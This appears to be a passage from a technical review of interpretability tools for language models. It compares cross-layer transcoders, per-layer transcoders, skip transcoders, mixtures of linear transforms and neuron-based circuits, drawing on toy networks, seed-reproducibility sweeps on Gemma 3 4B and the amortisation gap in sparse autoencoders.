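A cross-layer transcoder escapes part of this restriction, because its early latents can write the outputs of later layers. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that training rewards CLTs for using this freedom to leave out steps. They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes

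(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is 1 or −1, and the answer is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer compares the pairs:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1. If d changes to 1, g drops to 0 and so does i.

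Lange and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoders recovered the two steps, and their second-layer latents read only e, f, g and h. The CLT had 32 latents in each layer but used only eight in the first and none in the second. Those eight included one for each of the four inputs that make the expression true, and these four wrote the intermediate values and the final answer at the same time. A circuit built from this CLT runs directly from the inputs to the answer, although the network can't produce the answer without the intermediate values.

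The sparsity loss favors the shortcut because an active latent can write to another layer with little or no added penalty. In a TopK dictionary, the number of active latents stays the same however many layers each one writes to. Ameisen and colleagues used a penalty that depends on the length of a latent's decoder directions concatenated into one vector. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers has a concatenated length of 3, while nine separate latents that each write to one layer have a total length of 9.

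The tanh function further reduces the added penalty for writing to another layer. With a steepness of 1, a latent with an activation of 1 and a decoder vector of length 1 has a penalty of tanh(1), or 0.76. If it also writes a vector of length 1 to a second layer, the penalty rises to tanh(√2), or 0.89. If a second latent wrote that vector instead, the total penalty would be 1.52.

A shortcut needs more latents in the dictionary, even though fewer are active at once. With n pairs instead of two, the network could do the task with 2n + 1 neurons, but a CLT that gives every true input its own latent would need 2ⁿ latents. For ten pairs, the network would need 21 neurons and the CLT 1,024 latents. Lange and colleagues report that the second layer became inactive only with strong enough sparsity pressure and enough latents, and they acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible in realistic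 settings.

By this reasoning, a wider CLT has room for shortcuts that don't fit in a narrower one. Its reconstruction error would fall while its circuits lost intermediate steps, so the change would look like an improvement in a width sweep. Lange and colleagues don't report such a sweep, even for the toy network, so this is still only an inference.

### Evidence from language models

If early latents replace later ones, a CLT should have more active latents in its early layers. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with about 10,000 latents per layer and 12 to 15 of them active on average. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, which they also trained jointly, the number of active latents was similar across layers.

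In Gemma 2 2B, the most likely next token was traced back to latents at each depth over several dozen prompts. All layers of the per-layer transcoders contributed comparably, while almost all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution came from its first two layers. The two sets of dictionaries came from different sources, so differences in training may partly explain this contrast.

*Cross-Layer TopK* found a milder version of this pattern on Qwen3-8B. In layers 5 to 27, the number of active latents had a correlation of 0.85 with how hard each layer was to reconstruct, and peaked at layer 16. But the third layer received an average of 13.8 latents despite its low error, and the last layers received few, partly because earlier latents already reconstructed much of their output. The study attributes both results to the effect that Lange and colleagues describe, in which a latent counts only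 once toward sparsity however many layers it writes to. The study's selection rule may add to this effect, because it ranks each latent by the combined size of everything the latent writes, and early latents can write to more layers.

None of this proves that a CLT skips real steps. When several MLPs strengthen the same feature, a CLT is supposed to merge their contributions into one early latent, which also shifts activity towards the early layers. Lange and colleagues concede that a feature that persists from layer 0 to layer 10 can look identical to a shortcut past the layers in between.

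Their most specific evidence concerns the MIT License, a common software license that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer transcoders have late-layer latents for forms of "sell" and others that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. The verb-list latents were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Pushing these latents in the negative direction changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on a license the researchers made up.

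The CLT had no counterpart to the verb-list latents. Its graph connected the answer mainly to latents in the first two layers that identified particular tokens or were active everywhere. An analyst using the CLT would conclude that the model looks up a memorised text, whereas one using the per-layer transcoders would conclude that it applies general grammar and adds a memorised correction.

Nobody knows which account is right. The steering experiment shows that the verb-list direction can influence the model, but the model may rely on it less than it appears to in the per-layer graph. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT may be correct and the extra structure may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. They call their evidence from language models preliminary.

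### Replies and perturbation tests

In an online discussion, one commenter asked for inputs on which the toy CLT and the network give different answers, such as inputs with values other than 1 and −1. Such inputs are easy to find. Suppose the shortcut latent for (1, −1, 1, −1) computes ReLU((a − b + c − d − 2) ÷ 2) and writes the result to i. Four such latents, one for each true input, give the right value of i on all 16 training inputs. But on (1, −1, 0.5, −0.5), the network has e = 1 and g = 0, so i is 0, while the shortcut gives 0.5.

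The commenter cared about unfaithful circuits only where they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, because two models could multiply all numbers correctly by different methods. He also mentioned an unexplained finding that CLTs do badly on memorised sequences, which should be the simplest to handle.

Another commenter considered the license example a single missed feature. Lange answered that the loss encourages such omissions and that his group was working on more cases. The writer of a further reply had trained CLTs on Qwen 3 with a penalty that adds up the decoder lengths of each layer separately, which should penalize shortcuts more, and saw little change in how active latents spread across layers. This result casts some doubt on one part of the explanation, though the flattening of tanh might still have kept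 the penalty on the extra writing small.

CLT users rely on perturbation tests to validate their graphs, but these tests can miss a skipped step. If an analyst runs the toy network on (1, −1, 1, −1) and removes e and g, which the shortcut latent writes at the first layer, the answer i falls from 1 to 0. The CLT's graph predicts the same fall because the shortcut latent also writes i directly, which is not the path the network uses. Removing only e just before the second layer would expose the mistake, since i falls to 0 in the network but stays at 1 in the CLT. Lange and colleagues recommend breaking the connection between two layers in this way to distinguish a shortcut from a feature that several layers strengthen.

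Some evidence also suggests that CLTs keep intermediate steps. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report finding multi-step reasoning in CLT graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. On 18L, CLTs predicted the direction in which changes spread through later layers about as well as per-layer transcoders did, which would be surprising if CLTs regularly skipped steps that per-layer transcoders kept. Models themselves may also take shortcuts. When Gemma 2 2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", its graph has both a path through "Texas" latents and direct paths from Dallas to Austin.

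The better replacement scores of CLTs don't show whether CLTs skip steps, because skipping steps would also raise the scores. No published study appears to have measured how often CLTs skip steps in a language model, or whether wider CLTs do so more often. The test that breaks the connection between layers could answer both questions if researchers ran it on CLTs of several widths, with L0 and training held equal.

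## Transcoders from 32,000 to 1 million latents on Gemma 3 4B

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined whether the latents of wider transcoders correspond to anything in the MLP, which error curves can't show. They trained transcoders with 32,000 to 1 million latents on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, then checked which latents resembled a single neuron and which reappeared when they repeated the training from a different random start. The widest transcoder had 32 times as many latents as the narrowest, but little more than twice as many reappeared. At most of the widths, the majority of the reappearing latents were near-copies of neurons.

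### Latents that copy a neuron

A strongly active gated neuron responds to roughly one direction for each sign of its activation, so researchers can compare its weights directly with those of a latent. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a "neuron feature" if its encoder direction matches one of a neuron's input directions and its decoder direction matches the same neuron's output direction, both with a cosine similarity above 0.7 (0.6 in some comparisons). Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so matches this close are not due to chance.

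Neuron-aligned latents were common in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the second half of the layers, they made up 4 to 18% of the dictionary but 43 to 59% of all activations in the Gemma 3 transcoders and the larger Qwen 3 ones. Their share of activations was much lower in Qwen 3 1.7B (14%) and Llama 3.2 1B (25%). Neuron-aligned latents are also more selective than their matching neurons. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical one was active about a third as often as its neuron.

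### What the extra width adds

The sweep covers layer 22, whose MLP has 10,240 neurons, with TopK transcoders at k = 64. At each width, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders that differed only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. They count a latent as shared if the other transcoder has a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.7 to it in both encoder and decoder:

| Width | Shared latents | Shared and neuron-aligned | Shared, not neuron-aligned | Shared latents' part of activations | Neurons with a matching latent |
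|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 2,200 | 29.6% | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 3,400 | 24.9% | 87% |
| 131,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 5,400 | 21.6% | 90% |
| 262,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 7,800 | 20.4% | 93% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 11,500 | 13.7% | 93% |

The last column uses a looser test that compares only the neuron's output direction with the latents' decoder directions. By that test, the transcoder with 262,000 latents had a match for almost every neuron, and widening it further added no matches. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that widening alone is unlikely to make transcoders much better at finding consistent latents. They note that the widest dictionary's 22,000 shared latents barely exceed the MLP's own 20,480 units, counting each neuron twice, once per sign.

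The same results are also consistent with a more favorable explanation, that dictionaries learn frequent features first and rare ones later. Shared latents that match no neuron increased fivefold from the narrowest dictionary to the widest, by almost 40% with each doubling of width, and in the widest they outnumber the neuron-aligned ones. Together they accounted for 3.2% of all activations in the widest dictionary, down from 6.3% in the narrowest, so each was active about a tenth as often on average. However, they make up only about 1% of the widest dictionary.

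For circuit analysis, the share of activations that belong to unreproduced latents matters more than the number of those latents. In the transcoder with 1 million latents, more than 86% of activations belong to latents that did not reappear in the transcoder trained with a second seed. An analyst who traced the same prompt with that second transcoder would probably get a graph made mostly of different nodes.

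Shabalin and Piotrowski report FVU only at 262,000 latents, where it was 0.166, so we can't tell from the sweep how much reconstruction error fell as the latents became less reproducible.

Short training may explain part of the decline. According to the paper, the TopK transcoders all trained for 15,000 steps of 32,768 tokens, or about 490 million tokens. That is 15,000 tokens per latent at the narrowest width but fewer than 500 at the widest. Gao and colleagues found a rule on GPT-4 under which a dictionary 32 times wider needs nine to ten times as many tokens. The rule may not apply to transcoders on Gemma, but an undertrained dictionary would look unstable regardless of what the model contained.

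The result also depends on the activation function. In JumpReLU transcoders with 262,000 latents and an L0 of about 30, 67,000 latents were shared between seeds and only 13,000 were neuron-aligned. A TopK transcoder trained with the same code had 28,000 shared latents and 14,000 neuron-aligned ones. So the claim that most reproducible latents are copies of neurons fails for JumpReLU, which *Gemma Scope 2* uses. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain the other shared JumpReLU latents. Widening was also limited with JumpReLU, because transcoders with nominal widths of 524,000 and 1 million both had only about 262,000 live latents.

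These results all come from a single layer, so the counts may differ in other layers. Early layers are the most likely to differ, because neuron-aligned latents make up a smaller part of their activations in most of the public transcoders.

### Why two runs learn different latents

The seed test comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). In an SAE with 131,000 latents on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents had a counterpart in a second SAE trained on the same data from a different seed. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, the figure was 42%. The overlap was lower in wider SAEs and at higher k. It rose with longer training, which is further reason to suspect that undertraining affects the Gemma sweep.

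Many of the unmatched latents still had good automated explanations. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that every SAE in the original *Gemma Scope* started from the same seed, so agreement among those SAEs is weak evidence that their latents are reproducible.

In the Gemma transcoders, some of the disagreement comes directly from the starting weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski saved the initial encoder directions of a TopK transcoder with 262,000 latents and compared them with the trained ones. Neuron-aligned latents ended up nearly perpendicular to their initial directions. The other latents had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their random initial directions, with values spread across the whole range from 0 to 1.

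A latent that stays close to its random start can fail the seed test even if both runs learned the same thing. Suppose two latents each have a cosine similarity c to their own starting direction and are otherwise identical. The two starting directions are almost perpendicular, so the similarity between the latents is about 1 − c², which drops below the threshold of 0.7 once c exceeds 0.55. The median c is 0.48 and the spread is wide, so a large minority of the latents that match no neuron could fail for this reason. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that leftover initialization also makes their weight-based definition of neuron-aligned latents less robust. In a JumpReLU transcoder that started from weights of the same size, most live latents rotated substantially, which may help explain why so many more of them were shared.

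Two runs may also learn different axes for the same structure. In four dimensions, one SAE could learn the four coordinate axes, and another could learn four mutually perpendicular directions whose entries are all ½ or −½, such as (½, ½, ½, ½). Every latent in one SAE would then have a cosine similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with every latent in the other, so none would match, even though both sets span the same space.

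Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found signs of this on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable latents differed between runs but jointly covered a similar space. However, that space had an effective dimension of roughly 60% of the full space, and even unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap considerably.

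Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their lower frequency. If the same holds for transcoders, many nodes that change between seeds have little individual effect, and an analyst might recover a more stable circuit by grouping them.

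Agreement between seeds also depends on training choices, not only on the model and the width. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each latent's encoder to its decoder, which made two independently trained SAEs with about 65,000 latents more similar at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same division in TopK SAEs with 262,144 latents trained on the output of the layer-22 MLP. About 83% of neuron-aligned latents reappeared in a second seed, compared with 1.2% of the rest. They used a lower threshold here, 0.5, for calling a latent neuron-aligned.

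### Comparing derivatives on Gemma 3

Comparing Jacobians exposed the memorising transcoder in Olah's toy example, and Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the comparison to real layers. For a given input, a transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active latents,

J = Σ dᵢ eᵢᵀ

where dᵢ is a latent's decoder direction and eᵢ its encoder direction. Each term is a full matrix, and its entries are the products of the entries of dᵢ and eᵢ. This makes it possible to add up the neuron-aligned latents and the other latents separately and compare each part with the MLP's Jacobian. The measure is cosine similarity, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers. On this scale the memorising transcoder in the toy example scores 0.58.

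At layer 22, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3, and so did its neuron-aligned latents alone. The remaining latents alone scored about 0.05. A random matrix of this size would typically score 0.0004, so the remaining latents do respond somewhat like the MLP, but leaving them out did not lower the transcoder's score. In the late layers of six *Gemma Scope 2* transcoders, the curves for the full transcoder and for its neuron-aligned part were almost identical.

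With so few active latents, a transcoder's Jacobian has too low a rank to score 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski computed the best possible score under this limit. The MLP's own most active neurons, equal in number to the active latents, achieved most of that score and beat the transcoders by 0.1 to 0.2 in late layers. Most of the transcoders' shortfall is therefore not due to sparsity.

The test favors latents that copy neurons, because an MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron and a neuron-aligned latent reproduces one of those terms. A latent that summarizes a pattern across dozens of weakly active neurons matches no single term, even if the summary is useful.

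Derivatives also describe only the effects of very small changes. Suppose part of an MLP computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), and x is always either 0 or 2. The output is then 0 or 1, and the slope at x = 2 is 0. A latent that computes x ÷ 2 gives the right output in both cases but has a slope of 0.5. It fails the Jacobian test, but it correctly predicts the effect of removing the feature by setting x to 0, which is the intervention circuit analysts usually make. Shabalin and Piotrowski list the lack of intervention tests as a limitation of their work.

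They give Jacobian scores for their own transcoders only at 262,000 latents, where k = 64 scored 0.276 and k = 32 scored 0.225. More active latents seem to help. The effect of width is unknown, so these results can't confirm the preliminary finding by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues that the match gets worse as transcoders grow.

In two public cross-layer transcoders, on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, latents with a larger share of their decoder in later layers were less similar to any single neuron. The correlation was between −0.59 and −0.93, depending on the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski see this as preliminary evidence that the connections to later layers are unfaithful. It could also mean that these latents combine the work of neurons in several layers, as intended.

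### Better predictions with a higher FVU

On Gemma 3 4B, pruned neurons with a trained linear correction beat transcoders on KL but not on FVU. Before the correction, the pruned neurons have very high FVU, probably because a normalization step after each MLP rescales their output. The linear correction can easily adjust for this rescaling.

FVU and KL can rank two replacements for an MLP differently. Suppose 30% of the variance of the MLP's output lies in directions that no later layer uses. A replacement that drops all of this variance and gets the rest right has an FVU of 0.3 and a KL of 0. Another replacement that reproduces the unused directions perfectly but loses 20% of the total variance elsewhere has an FVU of 0.2, but its KL is above 0 because it changes the model's predictions. Training on squared error would favor the second replacement.

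The results on Gemma fit this explanation. Adding a skip connection from the layer's input lowered the corrected neurons' FVU but did not improve their KL. Across the models tested, the transcoders' FVU was between those of the corrected neurons with and without the skip connection, but their KL was substantially higher than that of either.

The comparison is not quite even, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map on KL as well as FVU and describe no such training for the transcoders. Some of the neurons' advantage on KL may come from that objective. Giving a transcoder the same linear map, trained the same way, would show how much.

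An experiment with ordinary dense MLPs is further evidence that low error does not require the right units. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained gated MLPs of several sizes to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. An imitation with 10,240 neurons, as many as the original, reached an FVU of 0.023 and matched 73% of the original neurons. One with 1,280 neurons still reached 0.152 but matched less than 1% of them. Reporting only FVU in a width sweep would therefore leave out how many of the original units were recovered.

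### What neurons miss

Transcoder latents have a clear advantage over neurons on specific word pairs. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each pair, they picked the latent and the neuron in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best distinguished the pair from text containing only one of the two words. They then checked whether the text that activated each one most strongly contained the pair. It did for 75.6% of pairs with *Gemma Scope 2* latents and for none with neurons.

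The information is in the neurons but spread over several of them. Classifiers that combined eight neurons recognized the pairs almost as well as those that used eight latents. Success also depends on how the transcoder is trained. On Qwen 3 4B, a transcoder trained to reconstruct with nested parts of its dictionary succeeded for 21.7% of pairs, but a plain TopK transcoder succeeded for only 2.6%. The width sweep used plain TopK transcoders, so it may understate what added latents can learn. On a broader set of 113 classification tasks, covering subjects such as sentiment, code and factual recall, neurons matched or beat the transcoders on average for every model.

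In one case, latents also separated meanings that individual neurons mixed. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons at layer 22 are active, and none of them is specific to red. One also responds to "transparent", another to colors in general, and the third to words that sound like "ted". A transcoder at the same layer had latents whose strongest activations were all on "red". Latents that match no single neuron can still be close to a simple combination of a few. The decoder of one "red" latent had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons' output directions, compared with 0.73 for the closest neuron alone.

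The results for addition are less clear. At layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, earlier work had traced base-10 addition to 28 neurons, and setting them to zero cut accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. In a transcoder with 131,000 latents, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents that write to the same directions. Removing the contributions of the 63 that closely matched neurons left accuracy at 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, but removing all 87 cut accuracy to 30.6%. This suggests that the 24 act as a backup for the others, though Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artifacts of incomplete training.

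With 10 to 100 active units per token, attribution graphs from *Gemma Scope 2* transcoders also had higher replacement scores than graphs from the same number of neurons, but graphs from TopK transcoders did not.

### Circuits built from neurons

If so much of a transcoder's faithful part consists of copied neurons, an analyst could skip the dictionary and trace circuits through the neurons. Such a circuit has no reconstruction error, so it needs no error nodes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits this way in Llama 3.1 8B, using the subject–verb agreement tasks of Marks and colleagues.

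Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than SAE latents. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to the units used, which were the individual numbers in an MLP's output vector. The MLP's second matrix produces those numbers by mixing the neurons' activations, which the nonlinear function computes separately for each neuron. Using the activations themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller at the same faithfulness. This probably accounts for much of the large gap that Marks and colleagues reported.

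A better way of choosing neurons, called RelP, closed the rest of the gap. RelP holds the nonlinear parts of the model at their values on the current input, so the rest is linear. It then multiplies the gradient by the neuron's change between partner prompts, as Marks and colleagues did, but needs one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, comparable to circuits made of latents from SAEs on MLP outputs. The researchers chose neurons with the simplified model but tested every circuit in the original one.

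Arora and colleagues used SAEs of only one width, with eight latents per activation dimension. Their result shows that neurons can match a fairly narrow dictionary, but not whether a wider one would produce smaller circuits. The SAE circuits had the advantage of being able to include error nodes.

They also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, and they picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Adjusting a single neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

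The drawback is that someone has to interpret the neurons. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that analysts need better ways to group and describe them. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things, like those active on "red", add to that work.

Neurons compare even more favourably with transcoder latents in mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small MLPs, only a few of which process each token. According to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Tigges and colleagues found evidence of sparse computation by neurons in one such model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A layer of the related Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, about half the number of latents in a typical transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder on one of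 these layers, and its latents matched only 26% of the neurons. They advise against transcoders with an expansion factor below four, which in practice rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models.

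## Changing the dictionary's design instead of its width

If most of the latents that extra width adds to a transcoder would not reappear in a second training run, the same parameters may be more useful in a different design. Several alternative designs have lowered reconstruction error by more than widening did, but most of them make part of the circuit harder to interpret.

### A linear bypass

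The rank of a transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed the number of active latents. With k = 32, a small change in the input can therefore move the output in at most 32 independent directions. The output of an MLP in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and the MLP's neurons can move it in far more than 32 independent directions. The transcoder can't reproduce the remaining changes, which adds to its error.

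Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a skip connection from the input to the output:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

This design is called a skip transcoder. W_skip acts on every token and does not count towards k. W₂ and W_skip start at zero and b₂ starts at the average MLP output, so the transcoder initially outputs that average for every token.

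Paulo and colleagues trained SAEs on MLP outputs and skip transcoders on four models, using 8 billion tokens for each dictionary. On the smallest model they also trained plain transcoders. They then measured how much each dictionary raised the model's loss. The detection score is how accurately Llama 3.1 70B judged, from an automated explanation of a latent, which of 100 texts activated it:

| Model | Width | k | Detection: SAE | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder | Loss increase: SAE | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder |
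|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 32 | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 64 | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 32 | 72.7% | – | 83.8% | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 71.7% | – | 79.4% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 75.8% | – | 79.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

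Skip transcoders did best on both measures in every row. On Pythia-160M, most of the improvement in detection over SAEs came from switching to a transcoder, and most of the improvement in loss came from the bypass. The size of the bypass's effect on loss is uncertain because the plain transcoder did worse at k = 64 than at k = 32. More active latents should help, so its training may have gone poorly.

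Paulo and colleagues compared the three designs at 32,768, 65,536 and 131,072 latents, and skip transcoders kept their advantage at all three widths. But they showed absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one, about as often as SAEs, though the measurements were noisy.

### What the bypass leaves unexplained

In a circuit graph, the bypass is an improvement on an error node, where tracing stops. It gives an earlier latent i a definite effect on a later latent j,

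zᵢ × (eⱼ · W_skip dᵢ)

and the product in brackets is the same for every prompt. An analyst can therefore follow influence through the layer and back to the tokens.

However, the graph does not describe how the bypass transforms its input. On Gemma 2 2B, the bypass matrix W_skip contains about 5.3 million numbers, and Paulo and colleagues leave interpreting it to future work. Their claim that the bypass does not reduce interpretability applies to the latents, since the detection score does not cover the matrix. If a graph treats the bypass as an ordinary connection, the graph's replacement score can rise because influence has moved from error nodes into an uninterpreted matrix.

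The bypass can also hide a nonlinear step. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x), and x is always either −1 or 1. The neuron's output is 0 or 1, and the line 0.5x + 0.5 reproduces it exactly, so a skip transcoder needs no latent for this neuron. If an analyst raises x from −1 to −0.5, the bypass predicts a rise of 0.25, but the neuron's output stays at 0. The graph would show a linear effect even though the model has a threshold at x = 0.

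For any input, the Jacobian of a skip transcoder is W_skip plus one term per active latent. Subtracting the Jacobians of two inputs removes W_skip and leaves at most 2k terms. W_skip can therefore match the MLP's average response, but any change in the transcoder's Jacobian between inputs must come from the latents. Olah's Jacobian penalty, by contrast, compares the transcoder with the MLP separately on each input.

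Paulo and colleagues point out that adding the identity matrix to W_skip turns a skip transcoder into a dictionary for the residual stream after the MLP. Such a dictionary could reach a low FVU with hardly any latents, by copying its input. They expect the lower error of skip transcoders to give better circuits, but did not test this.

### Active units that apply a matrix

A skip transcoder has a single matrix that is always active. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey and colleagues use many smaller matrices and activate only a few for each token. Their replacement for an MLP, which they call a MOLT, computes

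f(x) = Σ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) × UₜVₜx

The sum runs over units called transforms. The first factor is a single number that sets how strongly transform t is active, as in an ordinary latent. Vₜ reduces the input to r numbers, and Uₜ turns these into a full-size vector. Unlike a latent, which writes the same direction whenever it is active, a transform writes a vector that depends on the rest of the input.

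This could help with addition, for example. Suppose a model places the digits 0 to 9 evenly around a circle, so that adding 6 rotates every digit by 216 degrees. A transform that is active when the second digit is 6 could apply this rotation to any first digit. A transcoder built from lookup-table latents needs ten latents to do the same, one for each first digit.

A transform of rank r has about as many parameters as r latents. Lindsey and colleagues got their best results on Claude 3.5 Haiku with a mixture of ranks. For every transform of rank 512, they used two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32. With this mixture, a MOLT has about 120,000 transforms when it has as many parameters as a transcoder with 10 million latents.

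They compared the two designs at the middle layer of Haiku. Each step up in scale doubled both the number of parameters and the number of training steps, and the largest transcoders had about 10 million latents. With equal parameters and equal L0, MOLTs had a much lower squared error. Even the smallest MOLTs beat transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute (32 times the width and 32 times as many training steps). The transcoders' error also seemed to level off at the largest scales, while the MOLTs' error did not. Lindsey and colleagues warn that poor tuning may have caused the levelling off.

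Comparing MOLTs with transcoders at equal L0 favors MOLTs, because ten active transforms of rank 128 pass 1,280 numbers from the input to the output, while ten active latents pass only ten. A single full-rank transform that is always active would be a skip connection with an L0 of 1. The result is good evidence that MOLTs use parameters more efficiently than wider transcoders do, but not that they give a more accurate description of the layer for the same complexity.

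The larger number of directions makes MOLTs respond more like the MLP. On 18L, their Jacobians matched the MLP's substantially better than transcoders' Jacobians did at the same L0, and the match stayed more stable with scale.

What activates a transform is about as easy to interpret as what activates a latent. One high-rank transform was active on full stops and another on Spanish text. Its effect is harder to interpret, because a transform has no fixed output direction. Lindsey and colleagues train SAEs before and after the layer and use the transforms to label the connections between SAE latents. In this scheme, transform t connects a source latent to a target latent with a strength proportional to

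e_target · UₜVₜ d_source

The strongest pairs by this measure were hard to interpret, probably because many large products in the weights play no role in practice. Labelling the connections in graphs for particular prompts worked better. Some transforms performed recognisable computations, but many connections ran through transforms for common words such as "is". In one graph, a "France" latent activated a "Paris" latent through a "France" transform, which adds little to the explanation. The graphs were also more unwieldy than those of transcoders.

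MOLTs might also explain part of the error that SAEs leave. Lindsey and colleagues propose writing an SAE's error at one layer as a sum of terms, each pairing a latent from the previous layer with a transform, but they have not yet tried this. A concept too rare to have its own latent might be a common latent followed by a common transform. If so, an analyst could trace it without widening the SAE.

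*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) proposes a closely related design, the Mixture of Decoders. The paper's premise is that sparse MLPs such as transcoders reconstruct too poorly to serve as replacement layers. The design's matrices have full rank, which would normally require too many parameters. To avoid this, the transforms share one set of output directions, and each rescales their coordinates with its own vector. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that low-rank matrices encourage narrower and more readable roles, but say the two designs need further comparison.

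### Why a single encoder layer falls short

Other changes keep the decoder but choose the active latents differently. Letting layers compete for active latents, as in *Cross-Layer TopK*, barely lowered the error on Qwen3-8B. A more fundamental problem is that an SAE's encoder has to choose latents in one step.

Three features can have directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. If at most two are present at once, with positive strengths, every point in the plane has exactly one correct code, and a search can find it. For the first latent to report the first feature correctly when the second is also present, its encoder direction e must satisfy e · d₁ = 1 and e · d₂ = 0. Because the three directions sum to zero, e · d₃ must then be −1. When the first and third features are both present at strength 1, the latent receives 1 − 1 = 0 and misses the first feature,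 so no choice of e works in both cases.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves a general version of this. It assumes that a model compresses N features into M dimensions, with M smaller than N, and that up to K features are present at once, where K is at least 2. An encoder made of one linear layer and a fixed activation function can't recover every code, even when a search could, because its values before the activation function have only M independent dimensions, however many latents it has. The paper calls the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap, since an SAE saves compute by using one learned function for all inputs instead of searching for each code separately.

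The theorem applies at any width above M, so widening the dictionary does not remove the gap, but the theorem doesn't give the gap's size. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured it on artificial activations with 768 dimensions by training SAEs, freezing their decoders and then searching for better codes. When the data had 3,072 features and TopK had recovered most of their directions, the search raised the explained variance (R²) from 0.81 to 0.92 at the same L0. When the data had 12,288 features and TopK had learned mostly wrong directions, R² rose only from 0.40 to 0.42.

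Barin-Pacela and colleagues also found that a better search helps little without good directions. On Gemma 2 9B, gradient pursuit lowered total error by only 3 to 5%, which looks more like the artificial-data case with wrong directions. But the two experiments used different search methods, and the artificial data may be a poor guide to a real model.

O'Neill and colleagues also tried a more powerful encoder on the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 small. It had 16,896 latents and a hidden layer of 8,448 neurons. Its normalized error was 0.055 with 31 active latents per token, compared with 0.061 and 36 for an ordinary SAE. Automated explanations of its latents were much more accurate, with a median score of 0.83 compared with about 0.6 for the SAE (where 1 is perfect). However, 22% of its latents were dead, twice the share in the SAE. A third method, which searched for each code during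 training, had a higher error of 0.070 but only about 19 latents with non-negligible activations, so its error isn't directly comparable.

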